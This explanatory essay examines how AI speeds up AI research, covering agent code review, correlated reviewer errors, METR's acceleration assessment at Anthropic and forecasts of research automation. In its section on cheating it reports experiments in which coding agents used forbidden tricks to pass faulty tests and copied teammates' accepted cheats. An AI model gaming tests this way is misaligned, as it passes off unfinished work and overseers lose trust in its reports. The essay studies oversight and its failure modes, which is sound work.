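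Many users already let AI agents run commands without approving each one. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, and Anthropic concludes that they have changed how they supervise it. This is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). Users who interrupt for these reasons are steering the task, and they may not notice a dangerous command that doesn't disrupt it.

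A pull request comes up less often than a permission prompt and contains more information, so reviewers may treat it more like a plan. The evidence is mixed. Agents' changes to public repositories are now reviewed more often than in mid-2025, but Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both can be true if more projects require a review while each reviewer puts less effort into it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) warns that a person can keep approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention.

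### AI reviewers that miss the same mistakes

An AI reviewer can read every line and doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's test on old code, it also found bugs that people had missed.

AI reviewers' performance depends on which mistakes are left to find. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment in which twelve models reviewed correct and buggy versions of hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but the models also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

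Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 changes to the web framework Django that agents had written and that had passed a benchmark's tests. Stronger tests and a manual check showed that 55 of the changes were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model at any setting accepted fewer. For 32 of the 55, the bug report may not have required the behavior that the change got wrong, so some of these acceptances were defensible. Still, a reviewer that comes after the tests sees only the mistakes that the tests missed, which are harder to catch.

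Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of all flaws, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. The share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two reviewers each miss 30% of problems and their errors are unrelated, 9% of problems get past both. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, 16.6% do. Choosing reviewers from different model families might lower the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the share only to 14.5%. Using more accurate reviewers helps more in this example. If each misses 20% and the correlation stays at 0.36, 9.8% of problems get past both.

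The two correlations come from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who applied the same formula to pairs of open models judging whether statements were true. They read the judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

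Larger panels have the same problem. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes contain as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. Another panel, described in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), had ten judges worth about 3.5.

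This is a problem for the argument in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that coding agents can replace human inspection. The paper proposes requiring several agents, possibly built on different models, to agree before a change goes through, but it concedes that a model family may miss the kind of vulnerability it tends to write. Unanimous approval would be weaker evidence that a change is safe than it appears.

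However, the panels judged language tasks, whereas a code reviewer can run the program. Some evidence also suggests that mixing models helps in review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents. One review by the model that had written the code and documents plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the different model did about as well as the mix, so that model may have been the better reviewer. Song also could not verify some of the session records.

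Using different models also doesn't help if nobody has written down what the code should do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without an outside specification can only compare code with code. In the retry example from the previous section, two very different models could both approve the edit if neither knew that blocked actions must never be retried.

### Cheating that spreads through the record

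Reviewers who check changes one at a time also miss what agents learn from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed this test, and agents could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

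Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this record, 94% cheated too.

In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not stop agents from cheating. An AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which would be an excellent result for a check on what code gets merged. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one cheated anyway.

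Vaid suggests two explanations. One is that an accepted cheat looks like permission. The other is that even a rejected cheat shows the agent a method that passes the test. If the second is right, the company should keep the record of rejected cheats where people can use it to investigate but other agents can't read it.

Warnings from honest agents also helped. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once a cheat was recorded as accepted, most agents cheated despite a warning. Starting each task with a new agent also seems useful. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time. New agents that received only those agents' written notes cheated 39% of the time, not much above the 32% rate for agents that had seen no cheating.

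These rates are probably higher than in normal work, because no honest solution could pass every test. They also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't show that Claude models are safe in general.

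### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team of agents can also produce a bad result when each agent does its own part properly. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 28 sepsis patients among the 100 test patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept.

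Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.

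The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and fix it when they did notice. These three differences account for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams across the models tested. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group act less because they expect someone else to.

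The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it edit any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The gap between teams and single agents varied a great deal. On the task of building a news recommender, Mythos Preview's team scored only 3 points below its single agent, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. All the agents were Claude models.

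Whether people or AI agents review code before it is merged, each reviewer may approve only one change to one part of the code, and no one may have the job of testing what all the changes do together. A company can assign that job to a particular person, who also needs the authority to stop a release.

### Reviewers who no longer write code

A reviewer needs to know things that a diff doesn't show, such as how the safety classifier in the retry example reports a blocked action. Programmers have mostly learned such things by writing and debugging the code themselves.

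Developers whose posts Agarwal and colleagues analyzed worry about "comprehension debt", the gap that builds up when a team merges code that none of its members fully understands. Their opinions don't show how quickly people lose the ability to review, but the radiologists give some indirect evidence. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when they were given a wrong suggestion, a much smaller drop than among beginners. If experience protects reviewers from bad suggestions, a generation that never writes code may be easier to mislead. But experience was far from full protection, and its effect in radiology may not carry over to programming.

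Engineers also learn about a codebase by helping one another. One employee quoted by Anthropic says that work used to depend on small favors, such as getting a colleague's script to run, and that each one created "a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster but doesn't have this effect. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff stepped in during a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. When staff step in less often, they also have fewer chances to learn how the code works.

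Some loss of detailed knowledge may be harmless. Few programmers read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, and software hasn't become unmanageable as a result. But a compiler translates a program by fixed rules, while an agent decides what the program should do. People can ask an agent to explain its code, which helps them learn but leaves them dependent on its account. It would be safer for people to keep writing some of the code in the most sensitive parts of a codebase.

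### Why each delay becomes more costly

As AI agents get faster, human review takes up a larger share of each round of improvement. Suppose a round takes ten days of AI work and one day of human review. Dropping the review would make each round 10% faster. If better agents do the same work in one day, dropping the review would make each round twice as fast. A company therefore has the strongest reason to drop the review when its agents are most capable, which is also when a bad change could do the most harm.

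Competition adds to this pressure. Anthropic writes that without global coordination, companies will have to make hard decisions about safety under competitive and geopolitical pressure. It argues that a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads. The same reasoning applies to a slow merge gate, although a gate delays a company much less than a pause does.

Customers have a similar incentive. When Anthropic announced that auto mode would be the default, it told business customers that auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. These users may be more productive anyway, but the figure gives companies a reason to remove approval steps.

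Companies sometimes slow down despite competition, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training for two weeks. Faulty code also costs money, so companies have a commercial reason to keep reviews that prevent outages. They have less commercial reason to keep reviews that catch subtle flaws in a model's behavior, because those flaws may cause no visible loss for months. If computing power limits progress more than review does, companies gain little by dropping review.

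Companies can at least avoid rewarding careless approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person who oversees a change not benefit from its approval, and that companies drop targets that reward sheer output. By this standard, a developer is a poor choice to review their own agent's work.

### Alternatives to reading every change

If people can't read everything, a company has to decide what they should read and what can replace reading for the rest.

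| Approach | What people do | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Review by risk | Read changes to sensitive parts of the code | Risky changes that look routine |
| Random audits | Read a sample closely | Most individual changes, and any harm done before the audit |
| Fixed tests that agents can't edit | Write and update the tests | Behavior that the tests don't cover |
| Formal proofs | State the property to prove | Everything outside that property |

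Reviewing changes by risk makes the best use of reviewers' limited time if the changes are sorted correctly. Agents should not classify their own changes, and a person should review edits to the sandbox or the permissions, as with edits to the tests. Even with these rules, the retry edit would be treated as routine.

Random audits can catch such changes because they don't depend on anyone's guess about risk. If people read a share $q$ of all changes and notice a problem in a share $d$ of the bad ones they read, the chance of finding at least one of $m$ bad changes is

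$$1-(1-qd)^m$$

If people read one change in eight and notice half of the problems in what they read, they have a 6% chance of catching a single bad change. Their chance of catching at least one rises to 48% if there are ten bad changes and 96% if there are fifty. Audits are therefore good at revealing a recurring problem, such as skipped tests, but poor at stopping one harmful edit.

Fixed tests can check every change with little human time, and an agent can't weaken them if it has no access to them. But even good tests miss some faulty changes. Shen and colleagues found that a strengthened set of tests rejected 18.6% of the 14,446 agent-written solutions that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. However, eight of the 60 rejected Django changes in their sample were correct. Most of those eight were rejected because the new test required a detail that the bug report never mentioned. Tests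 also go out of date as the software changes, and people have to review every update to them.

Formal proofs can cover every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs tried. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take far too much labor for most software. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. One of the new results shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

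With a proof like this, a reviewer can read the statement of the property instead of the code. The proof checker follows fixed rules, so it isn't subject to a human reviewer's fatigue or a language model's blind spots. But a person still has to check that the property is the one the company needs. The RISC-V result, for example, doesn't cover larger inputs or programs with several threads. In the retry example, a team could try to prove that the harness never repeats a blocked action, but only if someone had thought of that requirement. Nobody knows how to write "a model trained with this code will behave honestly" as a property that a proof checker could verify.

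An AI agent that edits its own harness or training code would need several kinds of oversight. People could read every change to the evaluator and to the agent's limits, audit a random sample of the other changes, and use fixed tests and proofs wherever someone can state a requirement precisely. This would still miss a rare harmful change that looks routine and breaks no stated requirement.

### Signs that a gate has become a formality

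An approval rate alone says little about the quality of review. If 2% of changes are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them, and someone who never reads anything approves 100%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can become overwhelmed long before any visible failure. Other signs are more informative:

- Reviewers approve changes faster than anyone could read them. At 300 lines an hour, a 600-line change takes two hours.
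- Reviewers object less and less often, but the share of merged changes that later need a fix stays the same. If the code were getting better, both should fall.
- They approve changes to tests and permissions as quickly as changes to documentation.
- They can't explain what a change does without asking the agent that wrote it.
- More and more changes go through automatic approval or an administrator's bypass, and nobody looks at them afterwards.

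Each of these can have an innocent explanation. A quick approval, for example, may follow a long discussion elsewhere. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also describes a more direct test, which is to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 15 of 20 in one quarter and 5 of 20 equally hard ones in a later quarter, their attention or knowledge has declined. The team has to remove the planted errors before the code goes into use. The errors should also resemble ones that agents make, because a crude error tests only whether anyone is looking at all.

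## METR's measurement of acceleration at Anthropic

In late 2026 METR measured acceleration at Anthropic as the ratio of how fast the company's models were improving to how fast they had improved before. Anthropic's figures on lines of code and staff productivity describe the work that goes into the models, while this ratio measures the result. It can't show which step of the loop sped up, but it doesn't depend on counting lines of code or on asking people to imagine their job without AI.

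Experiments that measure labor uplift directly have become harder to run. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. METR started a larger experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes its data as unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the experiment probably underestimates AI's benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long they spent on each task.

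### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had more access than it expected, though it worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

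Anthropic could decline requests and redact anything that wasn't already public. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers mostly have to trust its reasons for them.

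METR took no payment, apart from free tokens that it used mainly for data analysis. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

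### Two years of progress in one

The public part of the estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees could use it. It compared the trend since October 2025 with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

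METR's central estimate is that the scores of Anthropic's models now rise 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects the scatter of the scores under one method of analysis, and other defensible methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all its evidence, including evidence it could not publish, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

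The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would distort the comparison and make 1.4 too low. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

The unreleased models make a large difference. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's published estimates had already risen from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 in the preceding weeks, and that the newest internal models raised the figure to 1.9.

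The internal models make it unlikely that a jump alone explains the acceleration, but a jump may have contributed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits well. A jump happens once, perhaps because a company trains a much larger model, while a steeper trend keeps adding to the lead over the old trend. There are too few models to tell precisely how much each contributed.

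AECI also has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. These benchmarks measure tasks with clear answers, Anthropic's models score near the maximum on more and more of them, and a model can score well by overfitting. METR is uncertain how closely the index tracks broader ability.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. That figure is consistent with taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale ($2^{0.8}\approx 1.74$).

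The 80% figure is far less certain than the 1.9-fold figure. METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the trend first changed, but that AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgment.

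The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's models may have started improving faster because of a training method that had helped OpenAI earlier, rather than because of coding agents. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025.

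This explains the timing well and fits METR's view that something other than AI helped in late 2025. It also fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, since that baseline includes OpenAI's earlier speedup. If Anthropic has only caught up on a training method, its pace should level off, and OpenAI should not speed up again. If agents are the main cause, both companies should speed up further as their agents improve. A year of data from after October 2025 is too little to tell which explanation is right.

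METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, so a doubled pace doesn't mean the loop has closed. Researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggest AI could soon make such contributions. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

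### From acceleration to labor uplift

Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubles the pace of progress, it must speed up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step separates software from hardware. Better algorithms let a company get more out of the same training compute, so Anthropic has called them "compute multipliers". A model's capabilities depend on training compute times these multipliers, which means that the growth rates of the two add up. Let $s$ be the share of earlier progress that came from the multipliers. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and total progress becomes $a$ times as fast, the multipliers must grow faster by a factor of

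$$1+\frac{a-1}{s}$$

If total progress doubled, this calculation gives 3 if the multipliers made up half of earlier progress and 2.5 if they made up two thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and how much AI contributed to it.

The second step separates labor from research compute. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so adding labor alone has a limited effect. If labor and research compute count equally, the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast with the same research compute then requires 4 to 9 times as much labor ($2^2$ to $3^2$).

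Cotra thinks the current figure must be even higher, about 10. As in the smaller loops, the easiest improvements are made first. In the past, hiring and growth in computing power made up for later improvements being harder. At twice the pace, the easy improvements run out twice as fast, while hiring continues much as before. AI's contribution therefore has to grow just to maintain the pace.

A labor uplift of 10 means more than having ten times as many staff, since ten people can't do ten times the work of one person in the same hour. Cotra compares it to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ryan Greenblatt used a similar definition in April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Under his definition, an uplift of four means that Anthropic would be as happy with no AI and staff who did everything four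 times as fast, including meetings and thinking, as it is with its current AI. At the time, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved this.

The squaring also magnifies any error in the first measurement. If half of earlier progress came from the multipliers, an acceleration of 1.3, the low end of what METR would have expected, requires a labor uplift of 2.6, while an acceleration of 3 requires an uplift of 25. The figure of about 10 is therefore a rough central guess.

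Other estimates neither confirm it nor rule it out. Staff estimates in informal Slack polls in October 2026 went as high as 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. METR gave the polls little weight because respondents had not thought about them for long. In July, Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculated the uplift implied by the eightfold increase in merged code. If the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, every standard economic model Kwa tried gives an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. That condition is doubtful, since Anthropic expects line counts to exaggerate the gain, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

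### The research compute objection

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute used for research experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in experiment compute explains a large part of the acceleration METR credits to AI. If agents let researchers write more experiments, a company has a strong reason to give the researchers more chips to run them.

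Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt in which labor counts slightly more than compute:

$$\text{software progress}\;\propto\;\text{labor}^{0.55}\times\text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

Suppose software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. If research compute stays the same, labor must grow by a factor of $2.5^{1/0.55}$, or 5.3. If compute doubles, it contributes a factor of $2^{0.45}$, or 1.37, and the remaining factor of 1.83 requires only 3.0 times the labor. This doubling must be in addition to whatever growth sustained the earlier pace.

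| Research compute | Labor needed | Labor's share of the speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.3 times | 100% |
| Doubled | 3.0 times | 66% |
| Grows as much as labor | 2.5 times | 55% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale, so the contributions can be added. The last row shows Tadepalli's case. In this model, if AI multiplies labor by some factor and the price of compute stays the same, the most profitable response is to multiply research compute by the same factor. AI then gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in that proportion attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, with 20% left for everything else. If the pace doubled, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.36 instead of 1.74.

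There is little public evidence that Anthropic expanded its research compute this much. Tadepalli infers it mostly from what a rational company would do. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of the post by an AI model, mentions some support from METR's interviews. One researcher described trying ten ideas at once to see what works, and another was limited by ideas and compute but "no longer bottlenecked on code".

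The result also depends on the price of compute. A company that needs more research chips must buy them or take them from training and from customers, and both become harder as the amount grows. For AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the amount doubled. Tadepalli concedes that the cost probably rises with the amount, and a steep rise seems possible because chips are scarce. Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips to research, but Tadepalli doubts this because frontier companies pay close attention to how they divide their compute.

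It is also unclear what should count as caused by AI. If Anthropic moved chips to research because agents could finally use them, METR could reasonably credit AI with both changes, since neither would have happened without the agents. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting the effect of limiting research compute. Under the same model, agents that triple labor would make software progress three times as fast if research compute also tripled, but only 1.8 times as fast if it stayed fixed.

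### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

The size and cause of the acceleration matter for Anthropic's own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company manages the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarizes it, crossing the threshold requires two things:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
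- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, which covered models up to July 15, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup factor just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the report's private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

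METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on November 5, 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has crossed it.

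Cotra's reading is reasonable if one accepts METR's central judgments, but each condition is open to dispute. The estimated acceleration is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2. The estimate also drops to 1.4 if the baseline includes other developers' models. The second condition excludes growth in compute, so Tadepalli's objection applies directly to it, although "plausibly" is a weak requirement that METR's guess of 80% would probably meet.

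A company that waits for proof of a doubling will recognize it late. METR's review appeared 113 days after July 15. At twice its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months. A safer rule would treat the threshold as crossed once a doubling is plausible. By METR's account, that may have been the case in July.

### Proposals to limit the pace

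In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down, citing AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. Tom's Hardware had reported in June, however, that Anthropic would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. After METR's assessment, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

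On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a middle course between a pause and an unrestricted race. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes the proposal as a series of agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

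Such limits need a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word or part of a word that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of predictions. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Karpathy's *autoresearch* loop minimizes the same quantity in different units. Unlike benchmarks, perplexity doesn't require anyone to choose a set of tasks, and models don't reach a perfect score on it.

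Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make a model far more capable without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A company at its perplexity limit could therefore use it to keep making its models more capable.

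Perplexity would also not reflect any improvement to the harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine's model, for example, had the same perplexity after 80 rounds of self-modification as before. An index of benchmark scores would capture such gains, but it would have the same saturation and overfitting problems that weaken AECI.

Tadepalli's argument favors limiting research compute instead. Chips are easier to count than capabilities are to measure, and the limit would apply to the research process, whatever kind of training a company preferred. But software progress would still speed up as labor grew, so the limit would only dampen the effect of better agents. Regulators would also have to know how a company divides its chips among research, training and customers. Anthropic's decision to drop METR's check of a similar split suggests companies may resist this.

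Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) covers a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law, but in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

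A ban on "AI that builds better AI" would be hard to define. A broad definition would cover AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time and most of the code that Anthropic merges, while a narrow one would cover only a closed loop, and a company could comply by having one person approve changes without reading them. A workable law would have to name the steps that people must perform and require evidence that they perform them, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. A ban that took effect at a certain acceleration would depend on measuring that acceleration, and METR's estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3 after eleven weeks of inside access.

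## Forecasts of AI research automation

METR measured how fast one company's models had improved over one year. Forecasters extrapolate from such measurements to estimate when AI could do AI research without people. Their dates range from early 2027 to the 2030s, partly because they weigh the evidence differently and partly because they are forecasting different things.

### What the forecasts are about

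The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts three milestones, which it calls the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark forecasts when a model could train its successor. METR has instead asked forecasters about the pace of progress.

| Milestone | Definition | What people might still do |
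|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Choose research directions and judge results |
| Self-trained successor | A frontier model can train its next version on its own | Supply the chips and decide on release |
| SAR | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Whatever the company wants them to do |
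| TED-AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Little that AI could not do better |
| Threefold acceleration | AI progress runs at three times its 2018–2024 pace | Any step, if AI speeds them up enough |

None of these is the same as a closed loop. The SAR definition compares two hypothetical teams, and a company that reached the milestone could still require a person to approve every change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between research that AI could do and research that it does, since regulation or slow adoption can keep people employed. A company could also close the loop with a weak agent, which would then improve very little.

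Clark's milestone comes closest to a closed loop, but like the others, it describes what a model could do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported it as a model "fully training its successor", whereas Clark's wording includes a model that could do so even if a company doesn't let it. GPT-5.6 Sol's work on GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't meet the milestone, because Sol did only the post-training and Luna was a smaller model.

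### The current forecasts

On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will likely arrive in 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the author, so they expect only months between the two. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, estimated a 30% chance that an AI system would train its own successor by the end of 2027, and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028. Clark thinks the 2027 figure should be lower because research needs some creativity that AI had not yet shown in a major way. He expects a proof of concept with a smaller model sooner, since frontier models are expensive and take much human work. If an AI system has not trained its own successor by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that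 current methods have a fundamental deficiency.

An AI that outperforms the best human researchers (SAR) could presumably train its successor, which is Clark's milestone. Lifland and colleagues should therefore consider that milestone at least as likely in 2027 as SAR. Their forecast implies a probability well above Clark's 30%, but they made it six months after his, and after METR's assessment.

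Others were more cautious about the same assessment. Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless there is a slowdown. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Most of these forecasters write about AI risk or work in the field. In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on general questions, to find out whether others would agree. The main question concerned effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. For example, doubling both the compute used to train a model and the efficiency of its algorithms quadruples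 effective compute. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When told to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts raised theirs only to 20.5%. Neither group would have learned much from better-than-human scores on day-long tasks, because many participants already expected them by 2027.

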